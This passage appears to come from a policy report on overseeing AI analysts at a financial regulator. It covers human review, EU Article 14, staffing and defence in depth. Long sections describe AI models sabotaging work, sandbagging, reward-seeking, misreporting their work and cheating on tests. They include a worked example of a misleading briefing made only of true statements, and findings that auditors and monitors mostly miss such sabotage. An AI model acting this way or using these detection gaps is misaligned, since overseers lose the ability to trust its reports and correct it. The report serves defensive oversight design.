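Judges have more experience with algorithmic advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, describes an experiment in which judges followed a risk-assessment tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and other studies in which people often overrode the advice. Neither finding shows how well people reviewed the advice. Some judges do better than the algorithm, but in one study of sentencing, the defendant's race was among the factors that predicted when judges departed from the advice. In a laboratory study, people with algorithmic advice predicted more accurately than people without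 it, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. So a human reviewer can make decisions worse on average, even while catching some serious errors.

### Green's objection and the EU's rule

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and argued that they rest on an untested assumption that people can provide the oversight required. In Green's reading, most research suggests that people cannot do this reliably. The requirement also causes harm by making a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can adopt a tool it would otherwise have had to reject, and when the tool fails, the agency and its supplier can blame the junior official who approved the result.

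Green would make the institution responsible. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The agency could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved this justification. A financial regulator could publish its justification, including test results, without revealing any bank's filings. A treaty body might have to share its justification only with member states.

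The research Green reviewed is older than today's language models and mostly concerns decisions about individuals, such as bail or welfare. Newer results range from Anthropic's 13.6% to roughly 60% in Yan's experiment. This range weakens the claim that people cannot do this work at all, but it supports Green's demand for evidence, because a body cannot know in advance where its own officials will fall within it.

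One of Green's examples was the draft of the EU's AI Act. Article 14 of the final law, as it appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
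- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed high-risk areas, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. High-risk systems that public authorities use before the relevant date have until 2 August 2030 to comply. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the listed areas include law enforcement, migration, creditworthiness and the administration of justice. A tool that only reads banks' filings might fall outside these areas, though its regulator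 could still use Article 14 as a minimum standard.

The article sets no rate at which overseers must catch errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to costly measurements of whether the oversight works. A system with a stop button and a training slide on automation bias could pass a checklist even if its reviewers approved everything. An opinion piece in FedScoop similarly argues that a reviewer at a US agency may satisfy the rule on paper but lack the information, expertise, time or institutional support to challenge the system.

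### The staffing dispute

Two US officials disagreed publicly on 21 October 2026 about the time human approval takes. Rudolf Rojas, the Agriculture Department security lead who would not give an agent his own privileges, said that cuts to staff and contract support made keeping a human in the loop "untenable". He wants AI tools to do the work and then report back, according to FedScoop's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*. He would allow this only where agents have minimal privileges, staff monitor the networks and tools continuously, and the agency has a good risk-management framework, an analysis of its networks and a well-protected zone between them and the outside world.

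Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the chief information officer at US Customs and Border Protection, disagreed. MeriTalk quoted him as saying that "[the] human has always to be in the loop."

The evidence supports Rojas on single actions, because having a person approve every step costs a lot and may catch little. But someone still has to judge what a tool reports, and continuous monitoring needs skilled staff too. At the same event, Kevin Walsh of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, said the government doesn't have enough oversight or ability to understand what the technology is doing.

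Phogat's rule makes the most sense for decisions that affect someone outside the agency, such as opening an investigation. But if the agency has too few staff to carry out the rule, its staff will sign off on decisions without much review, as Green warned. An agency with too few staff should give the AI less work.

### A procedure for the briefing analyst

A regulator could combine the three kinds of sign-off like this:

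1. An official approves the analyst's plan before it opens any filings.
2. Software blocks forbidden actions and lets harmless, reversible ones run. It asks an official only about actions that are hard to undo, and states the consequences in plain words.
3. The official sees the evidence before the recommendation, and records a provisional view of the bank.
4. The software then reveals the recommendation. The official checks it, decides, and writes down the reasons.
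5. A separate team places *seeded cases*, test items with known answers, unannounced among the real briefings.
6. When a reviewer reaches a daily limit, the remaining briefings wait.

The second step turns many small decisions into a few larger ones. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly suggests stronger warnings or an extra confirmation for actions hard to reverse. Yan's results are a reason to spend some of the saved time making each remaining approval request clearer.

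Showing the evidence first lets the official form a view before the analyst's conclusion influences it. The support for this is indirect. Participants in the West Point experiment and everyone they were compared with judged before seeing any advice, so the experiment doesn't show how much the order helped. An analyst that chooses all the evidence can also steer the official's provisional view, so ordinary software should add a standard set of figures for every bank, whether or not the analyst mentions them.

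Officials should record their reasons whether they agree or disagree with the analyst. If they only had to explain disagreements, agreeing would be easier. In a useful entry, the official names the pages they opened and the strongest point against the decision. The records also let the regulator look for bias in the overrides, which the sentencing study suggests is a risk. Some officials will start pasting in the same sentence every time, so a supervisor has to read a sample of the entries.

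Anthropic's experiment was in effect a seeded case, and a regulator can run the same kind of test on its own reviewers. The team might change a figure in one briefing, attach a citation to the wrong page in another, and leave a serious problem out of a third. The software must prevent a seeded briefing from triggering a real inspection, and the team should tell the reviewer what was wrong with the briefing soon after the decision. Testing the model itself requires different cases.

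The workload limit follows from an argument in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which treats human attention as limited. Each request uses up some of a reviewer's attention, so a system that sends questions about everything can be less safe than one that sends five good ones. Research has not established how many briefings an official can review properly in a day. A regulator would have to start with a guess and lower the limit if reviewers miss more seeded errors late in the day.

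### Staffing a review of forty banks

Suppose the analyst writes one briefing on each of forty banks every quarter and takes 120 actions per bank. Approving every action would require 4,800 decisions a quarter, which would take 240 hours at three minutes each or just under seven hours at five seconds each. A busy office would probably end up closer to five seconds.

The procedure above uses about the same 240 hours differently. The times in this table are assumptions that a regulator would replace with its own measurements.

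| Task | Number per quarter | Time for each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve plans, each covering five banks | 8 | 45 minutes | 6 |
| Review and adopt briefings | 40 | 3 hours | 120 |
| Review seeded briefings | 4 | 3 hours | 12 |
| Second review of briefings that recommend an inspection | 10 | 3 hours | 30 |
| Analyse some of the cleared banks without the AI | 5 | 12 hours | 60 |
| Approve letters to banks | 15 | 20 minutes | 5 |
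| **Total** | | | **233** |

The 60 hours spent on banks the analyst cleared offer the best chance of finding what the analyst leaves out, because this is the only task in the table in which someone examines a bank without first seeing the analyst's work. The task also keeps officials in practice. Cutting these hours may look like the easiest saving, but it would lose both benefits.

If each reviewer does at most four hours of this work a day, three days a week, a 12-week quarter gives 144 hours per reviewer. Two reviewers have 288 hours, which covers the 233 and leaves 55 for illness and difficult cases. They can also do the second reviews of each other's cases.

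This works only if the briefings are spread over the quarter. If all forty banks file at once and the regulator wants its decisions within four weeks, the briefings, seeded cases and second reviews alone take 162 hours. One reviewer has 48 hours available in that time, so the regulator would need four reviewers that month or have to stagger the deadlines.

Four seeded briefings a quarter make 16 a year. If the reviewers catch 12 of them, their measured rate is 75%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 93%. Sixteen cases are enough to reveal a review as poor as the one in Anthropic's study, but too few to compare the two reviewers. The regulator could get a more precise figure by testing reviewers on a larger batch of closed cases before the system goes live, which would also provide the evidence Green asks for.

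If budget cuts leave only one reviewer, the available time falls to 144 hours, enough for about 25 banks at the same standard. The regulator should then drop 15 banks from the AI programme and supervise them as it did before, because cutting the time for each briefing would leave an official's name on 40 analyses that nobody had properly checked.

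## Checking the analysis for sabotage and deliberate underperformance

Most reviewers who check a briefing look for honest mistakes. But the model may also have *sabotaged* the work, which means deliberately making it worse or misleading while it appears sound, or *sandbagged*, which means deliberately performing below its ability.

Limits on access do little against sabotage or deliberate underperformance. An AI analyst without email, memory or an internet connection can still mislead a regulator, because the harm comes through the briefing the regulator asked for. An AI inspector that can answer only yes or no can ruin an inspection with a single false yes, even though that answer complies with any limit on how much it may reveal.

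### A misleading briefing made of true sentences

Suppose the analyst reads the filings of Northmere, an invented bank, and writes this:

> Northmere holds a third more capital than the rules require. Loans more than 90 days overdue fell from 3.1% to 2.6% of all loans. Deposits rose by 4% over the year. No borrower owes the bank more than 10% of its capital. The bank changed its auditor in November. None of these figures meets the regulator's threshold for an inspection.

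Every sentence is true, and an official who checked each one would find nothing wrong. But the filings also contain these facts:

- Loans between 30 and 90 days overdue tripled, from 2% to 6% of all loans.
- Deposits grew by 13% in the first nine months and then fell by 8% in the last three.
- Three companies each owe the bank 9% of its capital, and one person owns all three.
- The previous auditor resigned after refusing to approve the accounts.

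The briefing omits the auditor's reason for leaving, and its choice of thresholds hides most of the other problems. A cut-off of 90 days excludes the loans that have only recently gone bad, a full-year comparison hides the recent loss of deposits, and a limit per borrower misses one owner whose companies together owe 27% of the bank's capital. The order also matters, because the change of auditor looks like an administrative detail after four reassuring figures. If the briefing had opened with the resignation, the official would probably have read the deposit figure with more suspicion.

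An honest analyst could have written the same briefing, since regulators often count a loan as bad after 90 days and annual comparisons are normal. So the official can establish that the briefing is misleading, but not whether it was meant to be.

### Telling the failures apart

The official should inspect Northmere whether the model made an error or sabotaged the analysis, but the cause affects what the regulator does next. The regulator should respond to an error with better instructions or a better model, while sabotage is a reason to stop using the model and reopen the earlier cases it worked on.

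| Failure | What happens | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The model misreads or overlooks something | Mistakes fall in both directions, whoever benefits |
| Bias | Answers lean the same way for a whole group | The verdict changes when only the bank's name, country or type changes |
| Flattery | The answer moves towards what the reader seems to want | The verdict changes when only the official's stated opinion changes |
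| Sabotage | The model makes the work misleading while it appears sound | The verdict changes when only its consequences change, and the model's account of its work hides this |
| Sandbagging | The model does less than it can | The model does better on a matched task with a different description |

Most of this evidence comes from a *paired test*, in which staff change one detail and run the analysis again. Each version needs several runs because verdicts can also change by chance, as some probably did in Rowstron's audits of research code.

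In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested models acting as judges. Each judge read a record of another model refusing an instruction on ethical grounds and was asked whether the model had followed it. The correct answer was always no. When the prompt said that a "no" would help train future models out of such refusals, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview answered wrongly 85.6% of the time. When the prompt reversed the consequence, it answered wrongly 16.7% of the time. The records were the same in both cases, so difficulty in reading them cannot explain the gap.

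The researchers picked refusals that Claude models tend to approve of. Four models from other developers were wrong in 1.1% to 14.4% of cases under the first prompt, but they might do worse on subjects where their leanings are stronger. A regulator should therefore run paired tests on its own subject matter.

### Training that rewards pleasing the grader

The way developers train models can make flattery hard to tell from good work. In *reinforcement learning*, a grader, often automated, scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. As long as the grader rewards the right thing, a model that optimises for the score behaves the same as one that optimises for the developer's goal.

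In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, while company leaders prefer honesty. The other's reversed these preferences. They gave each copy a task it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

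The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding finishing, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training. The model was an older one without the safety training that a public release would normally get, so these figures are not rates for current products. They do show that good behaviour in a test can depend on what the model has learned about the tester.

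If the regulator or its supplier trains the AI analyst on officials' ratings of its briefings, the analyst may learn to write whatever officials find convincing. Scoring it on what inspections later find would be safer, but would leave out most of the banks it clears, because nobody inspects them.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that current models already take unintended actions to score well, including playing down problems. Playing down problems would be especially damaging for a regulator, which wants its analyst to report them.

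### How often current models do this

The available figures come mostly from programming and AI research, so they are only a rough guide to policy advice.

The most relevant case is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers noticed that when they used Astra for safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. They built pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content, describing one task in each pair as safety research and the other as work on improving AI capabilities. According to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities work. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap.

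Explicit refusals explained little of this. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, the gap was still 4.7 percentage points after OpenAI removed refusals and every case in which Astra wrote in its reasoning that it intended to hold back. It shrank to 0.75 points only when OpenAI also removed every case with even a brief ethical doubt. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation.

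That explanation offers regulators little reassurance, because much of their work concerns fraud, money laundering and security flaws, which developers also train models to be careful about. An AI analyst might do less on those cases without saying so. Instructing it to be careful could make the problem worse, because such instructions increased Astra's gap by half.

In everyday use at OpenAI, Astra's written reasoning showed a decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. These are probably minimum figures for how often it withheld help, because most of the gap in the paired tests appeared without its reasoning stating such a decision.

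Models also misreport their own work, which can mislead a reviewer who relies on their summaries. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that its November 2026 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI had cancelled the release of an intermediate model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it explained its actions less reliably, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

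Asking a model whether it cheated is a weak check. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and all five broke the rules of a task at least once. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that when AISI asked the models about it, they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. AISI does not think the models were trying to deceive anyone. It found that stronger models were no more likely to cheat than weaker ones, and suspects that training matters more than ability.

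Outright sabotage looks rarer and varies greatly between models. Lynch and colleagues simulated an AI company running an experiment that the model had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one of 20, while ten other models never did in 200 runs. Disclosed interference was more common. The researchers had searched for situations likely to produce failures, so a regulator should expect a much lower rate than 11 in 20 in ordinary work.

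Training can reduce such behaviour, at least in tests. In 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research measured how often models deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to a task. Further training cut the rate in o3 from 13% to 0.4%, although rare serious failures remained. The later work by Højmark and colleagues suggests caution about the lower figure, since a model trained to please graders could also do well on such a test.

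Developers' risk reports combine evidence of this kind into an overall judgment. In an October 2025 pilot report, Anthropic put the risk from sabotage by its models at very low but not fully negligible. Its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 reached a similar conclusion. METR, which evaluates AI models, found the evidence generally clear in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) but wanted more analysis in places. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

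These ratings cover the chance of serious harm across all of a model's uses, not how often its briefings will mislead a regulator. According to NDTV, the February report also said that narrowly targeted misbehaviour was likely to be especially hard to catch. A briefing that misleads only about one bank would be an example.

### How well people and models detect it

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether auditors could detect sabotage. An expert researcher, standing in for a capable misaligned model, carried out 10 new AI safety experiments honestly and then produced 12 sabotaged versions with false conclusions. Twenty-five auditors with varying experience made 104 audits. For each audit, they had 90 minutes, the full record of the work and two audits by an AI model, and they could use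 AI assistants and run their own experiments. They knew that about half the projects were sabotaged.

The auditors did little better than chance at telling sabotaged projects from honest ones. In random pairs of audits, one of a sabotaged project and one of an honest project, auditors had given the sabotaged project the higher probability of sabotage only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The saboteur had planted 33 separate flaws. On average, an auditor who came across one identified it fully 17% of the time and missed it completely 74%.

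The saboteur in this setting knew the honest results beforehand, which probably made detection harder. A bank supervisor may also know the subject better than some of these auditors did. But few officials will have 90 minutes, a complete record and unlimited computing for every briefing.

False alarms are the bigger obstacle in practice. At one setting, the auditors flagged 51% of sabotaged projects and 31% of honest ones. Suppose the same rates applied to 10,000 briefings, of which 1% were sabotaged. Reviewers would flag 51 of the 100 sabotaged briefings and 3,069 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only about 1.6% of the flags would be correct. A regulator could not suspend its analyst based on one such flag, but it could use flags to decide which briefings to check again.

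Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is hard to detect because weak work may be the best the model can do. In AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, one team trained models to underperform on certain tests, and another team tried ten methods of telling them from honest models. Reading the models' output and asking them to confess mostly failed. Examining their internal activity worked better but produced false alarms. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct example from the test restored its full performance every time, but the same training also improved the honest models, so it didn't reveal which models had been sandbagging.

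A regulator that rents its model usually cannot retrain it, and a complex banking case may have no perfect example to train on. OpenAI does not expect to do much better with Astra. Transformer quotes the company as writing that it "would likely be unable to catch" covert sandbagging.

### Seeded cases and paired tests

A regulator can still catch much misleading work by combining several cheaper checks. One is to give the model test cases with known problems, such as the filings of a bank whose hidden problem came to light years ago. Staff would change the names, dates and amounts so that the model cannot identify the case from its training data, then place the altered filings among the quarter's real ones.

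The results support only modest conclusions. If the analyst finds the problem in all 30 seeded cases, it could still be missing up to about 10% of such problems, because a model with a 10% miss rate would pass all 30 about 4% of the time. Seeded cases also contain only problems that someone has already thought of. A model may recognise an artificial case and treat it differently, and a model that misleads only about one bank will pass every test that involves other banks.

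Paired tests cover part of this gap, because staff can run them on real filings without knowing the right answer. They could submit Northmere's accounts twice, once under its own name and once under another, or describe the task as a routine review in one run and a fraud investigation in the other. OpenAI used this kind of comparison to measure Astra's underperformance. Its researchers had first noticed the problem in their own work, and its monitors had mostly failed to flag it. A paired test misses any fault that affects both versions equally. If the analyst always ignores loans less than 90 days overdue, the two briefings will agree and both will be misleading.

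### Tracing claims to their sources

In source tracing, an official or a program checks whether the filing cited for each claim supports it. This catches invented figures. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes a model that could not find earnings figures for a Californian county, made some up and attributed them to a legitimate source. In another test, an agent that needed a web page to cite uploaded its own answer to the internet.

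The checker therefore has to confirm that a cited page exists and know who wrote it and when. The briefing analyst should cite only original filings and have no way to add documents to the archive.

Northmere's briefing would pass this check, since an omitted fact has no citation to follow. Staff can catch some omissions by listing the most important facts in a filing before they see the briefing, then checking which of them the briefing mentions. For Northmere, the list would probably include the auditor's resignation. Making and checking these lists takes much longer than following citations, so a regulator could do it only for some banks.

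### Separate analyses by unrelated models

The regulator could give the same filings to a model from a different developer and compare the conclusions. This helps less the more the two models' misses overlap. Suppose each misses 20% of serious problems. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 20% × 20% = 4%. If they always miss the same problems, the second model adds nothing and the figure stays at 20%. If half of each model's misses are problems neither can detect and the rest are unrelated, both will miss about 11%.

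Models from different companies may well share faults, because their developers use similar methods and much of the same public text to train them. Two such models might both treat 90 days as the natural cut-off for a bad loan because most banking documents use it. They will also read the same filings, so a bank that lies consistently will fool both.

In the study by Shenoy and colleagues, a second audit helped but still left many flaws without a full diagnosis. On a scale that gives half credit for a partial diagnosis, one human audit scored 21.9% on average, and the better findings of two audits scored 33.9%. Two audits would have scored about 39% if they had been independent and the flaws equally hard to find. The best AI auditor, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 37.1%, probably better than the human auditors, and humans and AIs each found flaws that the other group missed. But even when the researchers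 pooled the reports from all the human auditors and all nine AI auditors, 13 of the 33 flaws lacked a full diagnosis.

Even these pooled scores are generous, because reaching them requires someone to pick the correct diagnosis out of many wrong ones. The regulator also should not settle disagreements between models by majority vote. If only one model out of three mentions Northmere's auditor, an official should still check the page.

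The paired test on judges suggests that the checking model can have motives of its own. Lynch and colleagues found that a stricter definition of the correct answer cut Mythos Preview's wrong answers from 85.6% to 6.7%. Keeping the original definition but letting the model decline to answer cut them to 4.4%. With either change, the model often gave no verdict, so a person would have to take over those cases. A regulator can also avoid telling the checking model what will happen to the bank, though the model may guess.

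Bodies may come to rely on such checks more than they would like. According to Inc. Russia, AISI warned in a letter published on 30 November 2026 that when AI produces more than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems, and that errors those systems miss could affect later models.

### Human reconstruction and adversarial review

In a reconstruction, an official analyses the original filings without seeing the briefing, then compares that analysis with the briefing. The staffing plan for forty banks provides for reconstructions of five cleared banks a quarter. Reconstruction is the best of these checks for finding omissions.

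It is also slow, and people have blind spots too. An official trained to look at loans more than 90 days overdue could repeat the Northmere mistake without any help from AI. A disagreement also does not show who is right. When researchers predicted the results of six of the experiments in Shenoy and colleagues' study beforehand, only about 40% of their predictions were fully correct. A surprising conclusion is therefore weak evidence of sabotage, so the official has to find the fact or step that explains the difference.

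An adversarial reviewer tries to refute the briefing. For Northmere, the reviewer might be asked to make the strongest honest case for an inspection, using only the filings. This gives the reviewer a reason to ask why the auditor left and how deposits changed from month to month. A person can do this review, or another model can do it for every bank at little cost.

A reviewer told to raise objections will nearly always find some, so the reviewer should cite a page for each one and state which decision it would change. Reviewers can also stop searching too early once they find a flaw. In one sabotaged project in the study, four of five auditors fully identified one major flaw and the fifth partly identified it, but none found the other two major flaws. A regulator that finds one misleading threshold in a briefing should therefore redo the whole analysis rather than correct only that line.

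### How many briefings to check

Full reconstruction is too expensive for every briefing, so a regulator has to choose a sample. The formula for sampling a data centre's jobs applies here too: if a share *f* of a large collection is misleading, *n* random checks have a 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ chance of meeting at least one such briefing. For a 95% chance, staff need

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *f*).

With *f* = 2%, this gives 148.3, so staff must check 149 briefings. The formula does not suit a batch of exactly 1,000 with a single misleading briefing. The chance of picking that briefing is *n*/1,000, so staff must check 950.

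Reviewers may read a misleading briefing without recognising it, so the right-hand column below assumes that they recognise half of the misleading briefings they read. That is much better than the 17% rate for individual flaws in the sabotage study.

| Misleading briefings | Checks for a 95% chance of meeting one | Checks for a 95% chance of recognising one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of a large collection | 29 | 59 |
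| 2% of a large collection | 149 | 299 |
| 1% of a large collection | 299 | 598 |
| Exactly one in 1,000 | 950 | Impossible, since checking all 1,000 gives 50% |

A regulator overseeing forty banks produces 160 briefings a year. If three of them were misleading, staff would have to check 101 to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the three in the sample. Each reconstruction takes 12 hours, so this would take 1,212 hours, five times what the staffing plan allows for reconstructions in a year.

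### Why review should follow consequence

Random sampling works well against frequent faults, such as repeated use of the wrong year's figures, but it can easily miss sabotage, which may require only one false clearance. Suppose the analyst clears 30 banks and has hidden a serious problem at one. Reconstructing the analysis for five banks chosen at random gives a 5 in 30 chance, about 17%, of including that bank. The other 29 briefings can be flawless, so checking them would not expose the problem and may make officials more confident in the analyst.

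A capable saboteur could also choose a method that reviewers are unlikely to spot. Before seeing any audits, the saboteur in Shenoy and colleagues' study rated how hard each attack would be to find. No auditor, human or AI, identified any part of the two attacks rated hardest, but two attacks are only weak evidence.

The regulator does better to concentrate its checks where a wrong answer would do most harm. Suppose three of the 30 cleared banks hold £100 billion of deposits each and the other 27 hold £5 billion each. If staff check five banks at random, they miss a false clearance of a large bank 83% of the time, which leaves an expected £83 billion of deposits at an unwatched troubled bank. If they instead always check the three large banks and pick two of the others at random, the saboteur's best remaining target is a small bank. Staff miss a false clearance there 93% of the time, but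 the expected deposits at an unwatched troubled bank fall to £4.6 billion.

This assumes that a reconstruction always finds the problem. If it finds the problem only half the time, the expected figure for a large bank is still £50 billion, so the largest banks need more than one kind of check. The two random picks are also worth keeping, because without them a saboteur would know that small banks are safe targets.

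The consequences of a decision depend on more than the bank's size. A small bank might process payments for many others, and some decisions are much harder to reverse. A clearance usually deserves more scrutiny than a recommendation to inspect, because an inspection will test the claim, while nobody may look at a cleared bank again for a year. Officials should rank the banks from the regulator's own records before the analyst starts, since an analyst that supplied the ranking could steer reviewers away from the case that matters. They should draw the random cases only after the briefings are final.

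The answer that matters most to the inspector is a yes to the central question of whether the developer's code obeys the agreed rule. The two sides could put that question to several agreed models and to a human panel whose members both have cleared to see the code, and ask the minor questions only once. If the protected system released only the combined verdict, these extra checks would reveal no more of the code to the inspector than a single answer does.

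## Testing the limits together and keeping them in force

None of the limits described so far works every time, so a body will normally combine several, which engineers call *defence in depth*. If an instruction planted in a bank's filing takes over the briefing analyst, the analyst still has no email account, and an official still reads its draft. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which the chance of every safeguard failing at once is one in ten billion. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would produce that figure, but only if their failures are unrelated.

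### Why multiplying failure rates misleads

In Anthropic's study of human approval, testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier blocked 89.0%. Testers refused only six commands that the classifier missed, so adding human review raised the share stopped by about half a percentage point, to 89.6% (943 of 1,053).

If the two had failed independently, together they would have stopped

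1 − (1 − 0.136) × (1 − 0.890) ≈ 90.5%.

The gap looks small only because the classifier stopped most of the commands by itself. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked (137 of 937), but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). They were therefore least useful on the commands that most needed a second check, probably because some commands were harder for anyone to recognise as dangerous.

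*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) compared automated checks on 560 agent actions that a good check should block. Two Claude models each missed 10.5% of the actions. Both missed the same action 5.2% of the time, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were unrelated. A set of 174 fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4%. The rules and one of the models missed the same action 1.3% of the time, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were unrelated.

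Yang turns such results into an equivalent number of independent checks:

*n* = ln(*P*) / ln(*g*)

Here *P* is the share of actions that every check misses, and *g* is the geometric mean of the checks' separate miss rates. For the two Claude models, *n* is about 1.3, so the second model added about a third of a full check. For the rules and one model, *n* is about 2.1. Using models from different suppliers helped little, since *n* is between 1.3 and 1.4 for an OpenAI model and a DeepSeek model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research in which models' errors become more alike as they become more capable, so this problem may grow.

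These results support combining models with ordinary software, but they do not prove that the two fail independently. The rules and the model shared only seven misses, and no attacker was adapting to the checks. Independence is also not enough if a check misses too much. The rules missed 53% of a set of cloud-computing actions, which they did not cover well. Adding a pack of cloud rules cut the rules' overall miss rate by about a fifth, but the pack caught nothing that three models together had missed. A regulator should therefore judge a new safeguard by what it catches that the others miss.

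The count also depends on whether referrals to a human reviewer are treated as catches. One model in Yang's study referred 47 of the 560 actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if every referral counts as a catch and 9.8% if none does. Since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, a regulator should assume the higher figure until it has tested its own reviewers.

Limits can fail together for reasons unrelated to the model. If one administrator's account controls the analyst's file permissions, network settings and logs, anyone who steals the account's password can defeat all three. Researchers design *control protocols*, which are procedures meant to stay safe even if the model works against them.

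### A test plan before deployment

Staff should test the system as a whole because the results of separate tests can mislead. They can use a copy of it with invented filings and code, and should write down the pass marks before they start.

| Test | What staff do | Result that stops deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that must fail | Ask the analyst to open a file outside its task or email a draft; ask the inspector a 41st question when the limit is 40 | Any request succeeds |
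| Mismatched controls | Give the analyst one bank's filing under another bank's name; give the inspector code that does not match its description | The system accepts more mismatches than the agreed maximum |
| Attacks by outsiders | Let hired testers plant instructions in filings and code | A secret leaves the system, or the testers change more verdicts than the agreed maximum |
| Loss of one limit at a time | Switch off each limit in turn and repeat the attacks | Losing one limit is enough to release a secret |
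| Rehearsed shutdown | Raise an alarm without warning the staff on duty | Any access remains after the agreed time, or staff cannot find all the affected work |

A program that blocks email should block it every time, so one failure is enough to stop deployment. Limits that depend on a model's judgment will sometimes fail, so the body has to decide what failure rate it can accept and run enough tests to measure it. As with seeded cases, the failure rate could still be nearly 10% after 30 tests without a failure. Even after 300 failed attacks, the success rate could be about 1%, or higher if real attackers are better than the testers.

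A mismatched control shows whether the auditor has compared the material or just tends to say yes. The auditor passed Rowstron's wrong-paper test, which was such a control. Last year's version of the code, or a copy with one forbidden function added, would make a harder test. Rowstron's audit of the prototype also shows why it is important to test the system itself rather than its description, since an official who relied on the draft paper would have counted on limits that nobody had built.

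A failed attack is good evidence only if the attackers were capable and had a reason to try hard, as AISI pointed out in 2024. The body could pay testers a bonus for each success and tell them which attempts it blocked, so that they can adapt. It should also ask them to keep some attacks secret, as the evaluation company Apollo Research did when it tested Anthropic's classifier. After Anthropic had strengthened the classifier against the attacks Apollo shared, Apollo tried others that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Because a fix can weaken a limit elsewhere, staff should repeat the earlier tests after every fix.

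Removing one limit at a time shows which ones have no backup. If staff switch off the inspector's answer filter, for example, the model could send the verifier pages of code. A separate machine could check that each message contains only a permitted word, so that one software error would not release everything. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners also recommends *chaos testing*, deliberately making parts of a system fail. There may be no backup for some faults, such as an omission that only a careful official would notice. In those cases, the body has to strengthen the original limit or give the system less important work.

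*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing the shutdown by triggering a real alarm. The test would measure how long the agent takes to stop, whether staff quarantine everything it has affected, and how often false alarms occur. A regulator would withdraw the analyst's login, recall every briefing since the last successful check, and have officials continue the work without it. The regulator should also measure how long staff take to notice a fault. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity six days after its agents' intrusion at Hugging Face had ended, too late for a fast shutdown to help.

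A failed test does not have to end the project, because the body can remove the tool or data that caused the failure and run the plan again.

### A safety case for the inspector

A *safety case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AISI explains that it needs a precise claim about what "safe" means and an argument linking the evidence to that claim. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and makers of cars and health technology now use them too.

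The main claim for the inspector might be that, for the next three months, a named model version with fixed software and permissions can answer 40 questions about a developer's code while revealing at most 80 bits through its answers and wrongly clearing at most 5% of violations. This claim would need five supporting claims.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
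| The approved program is running | A signed hardware report that both sides have checked | One side does not trust the chip maker |
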